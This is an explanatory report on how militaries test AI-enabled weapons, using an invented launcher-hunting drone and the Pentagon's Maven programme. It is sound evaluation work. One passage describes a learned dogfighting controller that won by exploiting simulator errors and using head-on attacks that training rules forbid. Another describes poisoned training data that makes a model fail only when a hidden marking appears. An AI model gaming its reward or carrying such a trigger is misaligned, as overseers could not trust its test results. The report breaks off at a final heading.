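In the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems, Pentagon test officials advise against writing this comparison straight into the requirement, for example by asking for a drone that detects targets "as well as humans". That wording leaves unclear whether the drone must match the best person or the average one, and whether it must match them on a typical day or in their worst moments. People vary a great deal at the sort of task that armies want AI to do. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a briefing on the guidebook, likewise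 call comparative requirements for human-like tasks "problematic".

A comparison with people is still useful if the army measures the people first and then sets a fixed number. Suppose it gives 20 trained analysts the same video that the drone will see, with the same time limit. They find 82% of the launchers on average. The best analyst finds 93% and the worst 65%, and the average falls to 74% near the end of a long shift. The army could then require the drone to find at least 85%, with no more false alarms per hour than the average analyst raises. Testers could then tell whether the drone had failed without arguing about which analyst it should have matched.

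For a drone that advises an operator, the army should compare crews who have the software with crews who do not, rather than software with analysts, because it will field the software and the operator together. The software may find more launchers than an analyst can and still make the crew perform worse, for instance by giving the operator too many false alarms. Software and people with the same average error rate can also make different mistakes. If people miss launchers in poor light while the software misses them on sand, an army about to fight in a desert should care more about the software's weakness.

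### How often it may fail

The army now has to set a limit for each kind of failure. If the drone fails to spot a launcher, another drone may find it an hour later. A false alarm wastes a little of the operator's attention. An attack on a bus kills the passengers, so attacks of this kind need a far stricter limit.

An error rate is hard to judge without knowing how many chances the drone will have to make an error. If an army makes 1,000 drone flights a month and each drone passes 50 civilian vehicles, wrongly attacking 0.1% of them means 50 wrong attacks a month. At 0.01%, there are still five. An official who would approve a drone described as "99.9% safe" might well refuse to approve 50 wrong attacks a month, although both figures describe the same drone. The requirement should therefore specify whether a rate applies per vehicle, per flight or per hour.

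The Department of Defense manual requires risk assessments to determine how much testing a system needs, but it sets no maximum failure rate for any type of weapon, so each programme chooses its own. Some flexibility is reasonable, since an interceptor over the open sea and a drone over a town pose very different dangers. But a programme can also choose a limit because it is cheap to test.

### How many trials a claim needs

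The failure limit largely determines how many trials the test needs. Suppose the army wants evidence that the drone ignores an abort command less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that the drone obeys in one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it obeys in all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Testers commonly ask for 95% confidence. They want so many trials that a drone with a failure rate of *p* or worse would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all. This gives

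(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a limit of 1%, the answer is 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1%, it is 2,995. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the limit.

This is how the invented limits below translate into trials:

| Failure | Highest acceptable rate | Trials needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a launcher in clear view | 10% | 29 |
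| Flags an ordinary vehicle to an operator who has time to check | 1% | 299 |
| Ignores an abort command | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Attacks an ordinary vehicle when nobody is checking | 0.01% | 29,956 |

A range that can run ten live trials a day would finish the trials in the second row in a month, those in the third in about ten months, and those in the last in more than eight years. Live trials alone cannot support a claim that strict, and much of the dispute over speed is about what a military should accept in their place. Under the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems, testers should raise this problem early by checking that a requirement is affordable to test as well as testable in principle.

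A test that permits no failures can also reject a good design. A drone that fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. If the army allowed one failure, it would need 473 trials for the same 95% confidence, but the good drone's chance of passing would rise from 74% to 92%. Allowing two failures would require 628 trials.

Testers have to choose among these plans before they start. If they plan 299 trials but extend the test to 473 after seeing one failure, a drone that fails exactly 1% of the time has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%. Each further extension after a failure would raise that chance again.

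### Why real trials prove less than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that trials are independent, meaning that for a given overall failure rate, the result of one trial doesn't change the drone's chance of failing the next. Trials on a range rarely meet this condition. A team may fly ten passes in an afternoon over the same three launchers, in the same light. If the software succeeds on the first pass, it will probably succeed on the other nine.

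Statisticians can estimate how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose the team makes 300 passes in 30 such afternoons, and any two results from the same afternoon have a correlation of 0.5. The passes then provide only about as much evidence as 55 independent trials. A clean record supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 5%, not below 1%. Successive frames of one video are even more alike, so a developer who reports results on a million frames may have tested the software on only a few hundred separate scenes.

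The trials also have to match the conditions of the war. If the army expects 5% of its flights to take place over snow and plans its 299 trials in proportion, about 15 of them will involve snow. If all 15 succeed, the army can conclude only that the failure rate over snow is below about 18%. The overall claim of 1% may be sound for the planned mix of flights, but a commander could learn very little from it about a winter campaign.

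The army cannot realistically test every condition separately. For the vehicle finder, ten vehicle types, six terrains and a few choices of weather, time of day and camera height already make 6,000 combinations. At 299 trials each, the army would need about 1.8 million trials. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems puts the number of possible conditions in the billions to trillions once the enemy, friendly units, bystanders and other factors are included. Jordan and Sparrow conclude that evaluation has to extend beyond the conditions testers actually try.

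Designed experiments make this more manageable. Testers change several conditions at once, in a pattern that lets them separate the effects afterwards. For example, they could choose trials so that every pair of conditions, such as a particular vehicle and a particular terrain, occurs together at least once. Ten vehicles and six terrains form 60 pairs, so such a plan needs at least 60 trials, but it need not be much larger than that, which is far fewer than the 6,000. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends testing in sequence, so that early results show where to concentrate later trials.

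Designed experiments save trials because testers usually estimate performance between the points they tried, assuming that it changes smoothly from one to the next. Learned models often break this assumption. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems, these methods therefore tend to make such models look more predictable than they are, and they miss the worst cases. The guidebook recommends a designed experiment for average performance and a separate, deliberate search for the worst failures. A plan that covers only pairs of conditions could also miss a failure that needs three together, such as a netted launcher on snow at dusk.

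Bayesian methods reduce the number of new trials by using what testers already know. The testers state in advance how likely they consider each possible failure rate, then update those estimates with every result. If they start by treating all failure rates as equally likely, they need 298 failure-free trials to become 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, which is almost no reduction. But if they agree that thousands of successful simulator runs are worth 200 failure-free live trials, they need only 98 more live trials.

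The conclusion now depends on whether the simulator is realistic enough to replace 200 live trials. If its artificial snow looks nothing like real snow, the trials that the army skipped might have exposed the problem. Testers should publish how much credit they give to earlier evidence and show how the answer changes if they halve it. Here, halving the credit raises the number of live trials the army needs from 98 to 198, which shows decision-makers how much the conclusion depends on the simulator.

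### The assurance case

No single test will settle whether the launcher drone is safe enough, so the army needs an assurance case. This divides a main claim into smaller claims until each can be supported with evidence, and explains why the evidence is sufficient. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends developing the case alongside the system and recording possible "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false.

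For the launcher drone, the main claim might be that, within its operating envelope, it attacks no more than 0.1% of the ordinary vehicles it passes. Two smaller claims could support it:

- The software wrongly flags no more than 1% of ordinary vehicles. The evidence would come from tests of the model and from flights.
- The operator wrongly approves no more than one in ten of those false alarms. The evidence would come from trials with ordinary crews under time pressure.

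If the software wrongly flags 1% of ordinary vehicles and operators approve 10% of those false alarms, the drone attacks 0.1% of ordinary vehicles, so the argument appears to work. But automation bias could lead tired operators to approve half of the false alarms. The drone would then attack 0.5% of ordinary vehicles, five times the limit, even though the software had met its own target. The vehicles that the software misidentifies may also be the hardest for a person to judge. In that case, testing operators on randomly chosen pictures of lorries would make them look more reliable than they are. The army needs to test operators on the software's actual false alarms.

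Combining claims can also lower confidence. If testers have 95% confidence in each of the two claims, they may have only 90% confidence that both are true. With ten such claims, confidence that all are true could be as low as 50%, though it may be much higher. Pentagon test officials acknowledge that overall confidence in an assurance case is hard to assess, and that a case for a complex system can become very time-consuming and difficult to manage.

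The case may also become advocacy, because the programme office or contractor often writes it and both want the drone to pass. They can fill a long document with favourable results and leave out the unfavourable ones. A reviewer from outside the programme should therefore be free to add defeaters and demand evidence against them.

An army gains most by drafting the case before the contractor has built anything. If it cannot think of a test result that would make it withdraw a claim, the requirement behind that claim is probably too vague. At this stage the army can still rewrite "relevant conditions" as a list of weather and terrain. If it waits until a trial has failed in fog, the contractor would treat the same change as a new demand.

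## Testing the model: data, unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception

Once the contractor has trained the launcher drone's image classifier, testers can examine the model on a computer before anyone builds it into an aircraft. They give it recorded pictures, compare its answers with the correct ones and count the errors. A bad score is a good reason to stop and retrain the model. This is the cheapest stage of testing, because a computer can work through a million pictures overnight and nobody needs a range or an opposing force. But recorded pictures can't show how the drone performs when its radio link is jammed, or how a tired operator reacts to a false alarm, so a good score only justifies moving on to trials of the whole drone.

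### Pictures the model has not seen

Developers usually divide their labelled pictures into three sets. They train the model on the largest, use another to compare versions and choose settings, and hold back the third for a final test. Leakage, in which information about the held-back pictures reaches the model during development, makes the final score misleading.

Leakage often happens by accident. Suppose the contractor has 40,000 pictures from 200 flights and picks 8,000 at random for the test. Each flight produced about 200 nearly identical frames, so almost every test picture has a near-duplicate in the training set. The model can then succeed by recognising a particular field rather than a launcher. If the contractor held back 40 whole flights instead, the score might fall from 96% to 80%, but the lower figure would be a better estimate of the model's accuracy on the next flight. A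 stricter test also holds back all pictures of certain places, seasons and individual vehicles.

Developers can also leak information by using the same test too often. Suppose the test set contains 400 launchers and the contractor tries 50 versions of the model, each of which would find 85% of launchers in the long run. Luck typically moves each score by a couple of points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 50 will probably score about 89%, even though it is no better than the others. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the contractor will still tend to pick a version that scored higher than it would in the long run.

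The Pentagon guards against both problems by requiring government testers to use data the developers never receive. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, describes an obstacle to applying this rule when one service wants to adopt another's model. The services store and label their data differently, so the new testers may have to convert their own pictures before they can use them. If one service labels a launcher and its trailer as a single object and another labels them as two, a test on unconverted data would count correct answers as errors. Under the Pentagon's manual, testers describe each dataset in a "data card", but Courtney notes that no binding standard governs how they write one.

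The labels may be wrong. If analysts mislabelled 5% of the test pictures, a perfect model would score 95%. Testers also can't show that a model is better than the analysts if the analysts' labels are the only answers to check it against. Parking vehicles at known positions and photographing them is more reliable, although it costs more and produces fewer pictures.

### Results for each condition

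An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the army requires the drone to find 90% of launchers, and the contractor submits these invented results:

| Condition | Launchers in the test | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland by day | 700 | 665 | 95% |
| Woodland edge by day | 150 | 129 | 86% |
| Town by day | 100 | 83 | 83% |
| Any terrain at night | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

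The model meets the requirement only because most of the pictures show farmland in daylight, where the model does best. If the enemy moves half its launchers at night, the share the drone finds drops to about 69%. The night result is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 launchers, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 60%.

The table has no row for rain, although the operating envelope includes it. Testers should therefore compare the test set with the envelope before they look at any scores, and list the conditions with few or no pictures. The army can then collect more pictures, or remove rain from the envelope and tell commanders it has done so.

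If testers break results down too finely, into hundreds of small groups, some will look bad by chance. Testers can reduce this risk by choosing the important groups in advance and treating any other weak spot as a reason to collect new pictures.

### Whether the model's confidence means anything

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. The drone might show an operator a box around a vehicle with the words "launcher, 95%". A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 95 of every 100 vehicles it labels "launcher, 95%" are launchers.

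Testers check calibration by grouping flags with similar scores and counting how many are correct. In this invented example, the model raised 1,000 flags:

| Confidence shown | Flags | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 340 | 85% | 10 points |
| 85% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 15 points |
| 75% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 0 points |

The model is overconfident. An operator who trusts the top row will expect 20 false alarms among the 400 flags, but there are 60. Engineers often summarise such a table by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of flags in each row. This average, called the expected calibration error, is 11.5 points here.

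Developers can often correct this overconfidence with little work. They use another set of labelled pictures to rescale the scores, so that the drone shows 85% where it used to show 95%. This gives the operator a more accurate score, though it doesn't help the model find more launchers. Accurate scores also matter if the drone hides flags below a set confidence, because the army needs to know how many real launchers that cutoff would hide.

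A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 2% of vehicles are launchers, a model that assigns every vehicle a 2% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell launchers from other vehicles. Calibration can also get worse when conditions change. Scores that developers adjusted on daytime pictures may be far too high at night, and if launchers become rarer, a flag with the same score is less likely to be right. Testers should repeat the calibration check for each important condition.

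### When the war no longer resembles the data

The checks so far use pictures that resemble the training data. In a war, snowfall, a cheaper camera or new enemy camouflage can change the pictures the model receives. After such a distribution shift, a good test score may no longer reflect how well the model performs.

The Pentagon met this problem in Ukraine with Project Maven, which it began in 2017 to use AI to find objects in drone video. After the Russian invasion in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps sent staff to Europe to help run a targeting cell. *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Maven, reports that the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite images, pressed technology companies for better algorithms and retrained the models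 overnight, using pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software then began to find targets.

In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) adds that by May the corps was regularly passing locations to Ukraine, as many as 267 on its busiest day. This is good evidence that the retrained system had become useful, but weaker evidence that it was accurate, because the count doesn't show how many locations were right or how many vehicles the software missed. A single column is also a narrow training set, because it contains many similar vehicles on the same road in the same weather.

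*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews and a visit to one exercise, reports a milder shift during the corps's exercises. Soldiers saw an algorithm perform worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Development ran in 90-day cycles tied to regular exercises, so faults were found quickly. But while soldiers can easily see a box around the wrong vehicle on the screen, they won't know that the software has missed a tank unless someone searches the same picture.

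A new sensor can cause as much trouble as new weather. Manson describes an attempt to adapt Maven's models, which had searched satellite images for objects such as tanks, to work with cameras on drones that would attack ships. Developers supplied a huge amount of data on Chinese vessels, and the models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She says automatic target recognition on these drones has not been successful, but only partly because of the model. Algorithms also arrived late, offices fought one another, and engineers struggled to fit the software to many types of drone.

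Testers can look for such weaknesses before a war. They might train one version of the launcher model without winter pictures and then test it on them. If it finds 70% of the launchers, compared with 88% for a version trained on all seasons, they know roughly how much an unfamiliar season could reduce detection. They can also darken, blur or shrink pictures step by step to find the point at which performance drops sharply. Computer-generated pictures can fill some gaps, though they may leave out the details that would confuse the model.

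Another test is whether the model can detect pictures unlike anything in its training data. Classifiers often label such pictures with high confidence. Developers can add a monitor that warns the operator about unfamiliar pictures, and testers can measure how many it catches and how often it flags ordinary ones. If the monitor gave warnings on half of all flights, the crew would soon start ignoring them.

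None of these methods covers a change that nobody has imagined. Some changes don't even alter the pictures. Suppose the enemy starts carrying missiles in ordinary civilian lorries. The lorries look the same and the model still labels them as lorries, but the army can no longer use that label to judge whether they are a threat. Analysts would have to learn about the new tactic from other intelligence, and the drone might never be able to tell a lorry full of missiles from one full of food using pictures alone.

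Retraining a model in the field shortens the delay in adapting it after conditions change. In a May 2025 speech, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth described a tool that lets units train a specialised model in hours or days instead of months. He was then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. That speed is valuable in a war like Ukraine's, but a unit that retrains a model overnight also needs a set of test images ready so that it can check the model by morning.

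### How accurate Maven is

The best-known public comparison between a military vision system and human analysts comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. As of 2024, Maven correctly identified objects 60% of the time, and the analysts did so 84% of the time in the same evaluations, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Bloomberg had reported the comparison earlier. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry still called these the most recent test data available to the public.

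"Maven" can refer either to the models that recognise targets or to the Maven Smart System, the software platform on which staff view those models' detections along with many other kinds of data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* makes this distinction. The 60% figure seems to describe the recognition models, because it concerns identifying objects.

The figures are hard to interpret because Kane and Chaudhry don't report the number of pictures, the terrain, the type of sensor or the time limit, and they don't explain how the corps scored an answer. If the 60% is recall, an analyst who relied on the software would miss 40 of every 100 tanks. If it is precision, the software might find all 100 and also flag 67 lorries, which an analyst could check and reject.

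The comparison also tests software and people separately, although the corps uses them together. According to Kraus, more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, yet during one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. If the 60% and 84% are shares of objects found, and people and software make unrelated mistakes, a team that keeps every correct detection would find about 94%, because the software would catch 60% of what the analysts missed. The team would still find only 84% if the software missed everything the analysts did. The corps could settle this by publishing how many objects both missed.

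Maven may therefore have been useful despite its low accuracy. Probasco found that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. That is an impressive gain in efficiency, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. In the 2024 evaluations, Maven did worse than humans at the task the corps measured, which counts against one Maven team member's claim to Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

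The models have probably changed a great deal since then, but no later accuracy figure appears to be public. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* web page lists objectives the agency has helped commanders with, including improving Maven's models "to meet or exceed" human performance. It gives no figure and doesn't make clear whether the models have reached that level. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024, but it is comparing productivity in exercises, not how often the models recognise a vehicle correctly.

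Whitworth said that the delay in running Maven's models had improved by 80% in a year, and called speed "the best way to measure" progress. Speed matters when a target is moving, but a model can become much faster without becoming more accurate. He also announced that his agency had accredited two models, one of which Maven uses. In Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*, he defined accreditation as an evaluation of how a programme develops and tests its models. It may well catch leakage and poor labels, but outsiders don't learn a model's score or the score it needs to pass.

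Critics have no accuracy figures either. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, writes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Casualty counts can't show how accurate it is, because they also depend on how many strikes a military carries out and where. Kane and Chaudhry assert that no one, even inside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications in the 2026 war with Iran were correct, but outsiders could hardly know what classified records contain. The safer conclusion is that the Pentagon has published nothing that would let anyone check. The 60% figure is now mainly of historical interest, and no public figure has replaced it.

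### Deliberate deception

An enemy can search for a model's worst failures, so average scores are a poor guide to how well it will resist deception. Suppose that one in every 1,000 paint schemes makes the launcher model fail. The model would succeed 99.9% of the time in a test with randomly chosen schemes. But an enemy who discovered one of the bad schemes could paint every launcher with it, and the drone would find almost none of them.

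In the corps's first exercise with the targeting system, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in a satellite image, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The inflatable was a sensible stand-in for a real tank in an early demonstration, but in a war the same detection could waste a missile on a decoy. Testers therefore need images of decoys labeled as decoys, and a separate count of how often the model distinguishes them from real vehicles. The model may be unable to do this with some sensors, in which case the army will need a second source of information.

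An enemy can also change how real vehicles look, using nets, paint or added shapes. Researchers can sometimes change a model's answer by altering a digital picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Paint on a real launcher may not have the same effect, because the drone films the launcher from many angles and in changing light. Testers should state whether a deception worked only on digital pictures or also on a real object in front of a camera.

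The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. For some models, engineers can prove that no change to a particular picture below a certain size will alter the model's answer. Such a proof is stronger than any number of successful trials, but it applies only to that picture and that kind of change. These proofs normally cover much smaller changes than a tarpaulin over half the launcher.

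Corrupted training data are harder to detect. Someone with access to the data could add misleading examples so that the model behaves normally until a particular marking appears in a picture. A held-out test would probably miss this, because ordinary test pictures don't contain the marking. If the test pictures come from the same corrupted collection, the test may even count the wrong answer as correct. Testers can reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by tracing where the data came from, looking for odd groups of examples, and comparing the model with one trained on independent data.

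An enemy may also feed false information to the sensors or fake images to the analysts. People are an imperfect safeguard against this. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) asked 32 intelligence analysts to distinguish real images from AI-generated ones and collected 2,544 judgements. The analysts were right 72% of the time before training. Training raised their accuracy by about nine percentage points, which would still leave nearly one image in five misjudged. The study tested people rather than a targeting model, so it indicates how much protection a human reviewer might add, but not how easily fake images would deceive the software.

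### What a red team can establish

A red team's most important finding about a perception model is what an enemy would need to fool it. For the launcher drone, the team might report that, with a copy of the model and two weeks' work, it cut the share of launchers the drone found from 90% to 35% when the drone looked straight down, but only to 80% when it looked from the side. Without a copy, the team might have got the share no lower than 75% from either angle. The army would then know that it must protect the model from theft and should have the drone look from more than one direction.

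The team should also record whether the model's confidence fell when it made a mistake, and whether a person looking at the same picture would have noticed the trick. A disguise that fools the model but is obvious to an operator is much less dangerous in a supervised drone than in one that attacks by itself. The team should include failed attempts to fool the model, because they show which ideas it tried and which it never considered. Details of successful attacks normally have to stay secret, so an outside reader may see only a summary.

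Red-team results from different US services may not be comparable because, as Courtney points out, each service decides which adversarial tests are necessary and how much evidence is enough. Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write common standards for assessing models, but Kane and Chaudhry reported in August 2026 that the team did not yet exist.

A model that passes the red team's test has resisted one group with a certain amount of skill, time and access. The formula that turned 299 clean trials into a 1% failure limit doesn't apply, because an enemy won't pick its best tricks at random from those the testers tried. Developers usually retrain the model on whatever fooled it, which protects it against those deceptions and perhaps similar ones. A different opponent may try other deceptions, and can keep trying for as long as the war lasts. The assurance case should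 therefore state the red team's skill, time and access beside the test result. If the team worked without a copy of the model, the army should reassess the claim as soon as the enemy captures a drone, because the enemy may then have a copy.

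## Testing the whole weapon: simulation, range trials and realistic operations

The launcher drone also has flight software, a camera that shakes, a radio, an airframe and a crew, and many faults arise when two of these interact. Testers therefore work up to the complete weapon in stages, starting with a simulated drone and finishing with real drones that ordinary soldiers fly against people trying to defeat them. The cost of each flight rises with each stage.

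### Flying in software

To simulate a flight, engineers connect the drone's decision-making software to computer models of its body, its sensors and its surroundings, including weather, vehicles and enemy jammers. The models are expensive to build, but each simulated flight then costs very little. If a search flight lasts 30 minutes and a computer can simulate it at ten times normal speed, a hundred such computers can complete 48,000 flights a day, more than the nearly 30,000 trials that the army's strictest limit requires.

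The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems warns that some decision software works properly only at normal speed. At that speed, a hundred computers could run 4,800 simulated flights a day. The contractor may also refuse to give testers a copy of the software that runs in a simulator, so the army should secure access to one in the contract.

A simulator contains only what its builders put into it, and engineers call the differences between simulation and reality the "reality gap". Suppose the drone's flight controller scored best in simulation by turning sharply to keep a moving launcher in view. The simulated camera delivered each picture instantly, but the real one takes a fifth of a second. At 60 degrees a second, the real drone steers by a picture that is 12 degrees out of date. It swings past the launcher, corrects too late, swings past it again and loses the target.

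Learned controllers are especially likely to perform worse in reality than in simulation, because training rewards whatever scores well, including tricks that depend on the simulator's errors. In August 2020, one such controller beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The simulator gave the controller perfect information about its opponent's position. The controller also won by attacking head-on at very close range, which US training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide.

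### Checking the simulator against real flights

To validate a simulator, testers write down its predictions, fly the real drone under the same conditions and compare the results. In this invented example, each flight passes one launcher:

| Condition | Simulator's prediction | Found in 20 live flights |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and clear | 92% | 18 (90%) |
| Strong wind | 90% | 13 (65%) |
| Jamming | 85% | 9 (45%) |

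If the simulator were right about wind, a result as poor as 13 out of 20 would occur only about once in 400 such tests. The army might reasonably accept the simulator for calm weather and reject it for wind and jamming. Official approval of a simulator for a stated use is called accreditation. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers must focus this work on how faithfully the simulator represents the weapon's performance and environment. They must also record the hardware and software versions, since a new camera could invalidate an earlier comparison.

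Even the good result in calm weather, 18 finds in 20 flights, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Narrowing that range takes more live flights, so a simulator reduces the number an army needs but can't replace them entirely. Twenty flights also provide almost no information about failures that occur once in 10,000 flights, which are often the ones the army bought the simulator to study.

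Testers should compare flight paths and reaction times as well as final scores, because two errors can cancel out. For example, a simulated camera that is too sharp may offset simulated camouflage that is too effective. If engineers then adjust the simulator to match the live results, they need to check it against fresh flights, just as developers need to test a model on pictures it has never seen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has recommended that the Pentagon require repeated testing with digital twins, simulations that engineers keep matched to a particular real product.

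### From the bench to a live opponent

Engineers next put the drone's actual computer and radio on a bench and feed them simulated pictures and signals. This exposes messages that one component sends and another can't read, and any accuracy lost in shrinking the model to fit a small computer. It also exposes camera delay if the set-up includes the real camera electronics. The bench runs in real time, so one set of equipment completes at most 48 half-hour flights a day. Bench tests still don't reproduce vibration, glare, or the cold that drains the battery.

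A team can fly the software on a small, cheap aircraft before risking the real airframe. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends this for finding faults early, but warns that a substitute may not behave like the full weapon and may lack the computing power to run the weapon's software.

On a range, the team flies the real drone over vehicles whose positions it has recorded. This is the first test in which the weather, the airframe and the sensors act on the software together. But crews and engineers soon get to know the ground, and safety rules keep people and other aircraft out of the way. Testers can add some of what is missing by connecting the real drone to a simulation. The drone might fly over an empty field while its computer receives signals from simulated air-defence batteries and from friendly aircraft flown by pilots in ground simulators. This lets testers study dangerous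 encounters safely, but the realism depends on the same models that needed checking earlier.

In operational trials, the opposing force should be free to combine countermeasures, because the drone may cope with jamming or decoys alone but fail when it meets both. These trials also show how operators behave under pressure. The trials occupy soldiers, equipment and land for weeks, so the army can rarely repeat them often enough to catch uncommon faults.

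The opposing force in a trial also can't use every attack an enemy might. Jamming satellite navigation can disrupt civilian aircraft far from a range, so armies restrict it at home. But in combat, Ukrainian troops found that Ghost, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Anduril, struggled against Russian jamming, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Testers should list the attacks that the opposing force could not use, so that commanders know what the drone hasn't been tested against.

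### Keeping a trial safe

Nobody can predict everything a learned controller will do in a real aircraft, so engineers can add a second, much simpler program that checks a few measurable limits and takes over if the controller breaks one. The Pentagon's test officials call this run-time assurance and describe the monitor as a deterministic "wrapper", meaning that the same readings always trigger the same response. For the launcher drone, the monitor might check height, speed and the distance to other aircraft, and fly the drone home if any reading is outside its limit. Because people write its few rules by hand, testers can examine it far more thoroughly than the controller.

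The monitor must also act early enough. Suppose the drone is flying at 40 metres a second towards the edge of the range. If the monitor takes a second to respond, the drone covers 40 metres before it starts to turn, and then needs about 160 metres to turn away in a 45-degree bank. The monitor must therefore be triggered at least 200 metres from the edge. With a wind of 15 metres a second behind the drone, that distance grows to about 330 metres. A fixed trigger line is unsafe unless the engineers have allowed for the worst wind in which they will fly.

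An abort link lets a person end a drone's flight. It should have its own radio and power supply, so that a fault that disables the drone doesn't also disable the link. Testers should jam the link to see what the drone does when it loses the signal. Flying home may be the best response for an aircraft. Stopping may suit a ground robot, though it can be dangerous if other machines are moving nearby.

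But no simple rule distinguishes a launcher from a lorry. A monitor can keep the drone inside a set area and block attacks outside it, but can't check whether the drone has chosen the right target within it, so even a good monitor should provide only limited reassurance about an autonomous weapon. Testers must also count the monitor's interventions. If it steps in on 6 of 200 flights and no drone crashes, a report of "no crashes" is true but leaves out that the controller broke its limits on 3% of flights. The monitor also needs testing, and it uses some of the drone's computing power.

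The best-known example of a test team using such protection to change learned software quickly is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can make it handle like other aircraft. DARPA announced in April 2024 that its team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 a learned controller flew the X-62A in dogfights against a piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other. Safety pilots on board could switch the controller off but did not need to during the dogfights.

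The team could fly each version without first proving it safe in every situation, because developers tried new versions in simulators first and a separate system could return control to the pilots if the aircraft exceeded preset limits. This is a sensible way to approve an experimental flight, but it isn't enough to approve a weapon for war, because a drone has no pilot on board to take over. The totals also don't show how much retesting each change received. DARPA did not announce who won, so the flights are better evidence about safe testing than about skill in combat.

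### Manual 5000.101 and the 2025 guidebook

The Pentagon's main rules for this stage are in Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It implements *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which governs operational and live-fire testing of all kinds of equipment. Live-fire tests examine how well a weapon survives attack and destroys its targets.

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate an AI model inside the complete system. If a weapon uses several models, they must consider each one and the combined result, because a small error in the launcher classifier, for example, may become a large one when the flight planner acts on it. Live-fire tests must include attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting its data, deceiving it or questioning it to extract information. Test plans must state when developers retrain a model, including during the trial, and which tests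 will follow. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Under the manual, testers should also support ways of disengaging a fielded system or returning it to an earlier version.

These rules are demanding, but the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning is a leading method for teaching machines to manoeuvre, and developers used it to train the X-62A's controllers. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can also approve exceptions for the programmes it oversees most closely.

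The September 2025 guidebook discusses how to test systems that learn, but it is advice for developmental testers and explicitly not a directive. It recommends run-time monitors and records of what the software perceived and how it reached each decision. If the drone flies past a launcher, engineers can use the records to find out whether the camera missed it or the planner ignored a correct detection, although records from a learned model can be hard to interpret.

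The guidebook also recommends certifying an autonomous system one task at a time, much as people earn separate licences for cars and lorries. The army could approve the launcher drone for daylight searches over farmland while night trials continue. This is one of the guidebook's most useful ideas for a military in a hurry, because soldiers get a tested capability early, but it works only if commanders keep to those limits even when the enemy moves at night. Test officials also suggest plotting failures over time to predict when a system will be ready, but they caution that most such predictions ignore changes in the environment.

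The manual was still in force in mid-2026. In July, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed it with its original date and no amendment. In June, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, showed no change to the parent instruction, but the log is incomplete because it omits the September 2025 guidebook. No replacement for the guidebook appears to be public. The manual may need revision once the Pentagon rewrites Directive 3000.09, because test plans for autonomous weapons have to satisfy that directive.

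### Failures in the 2025 trials

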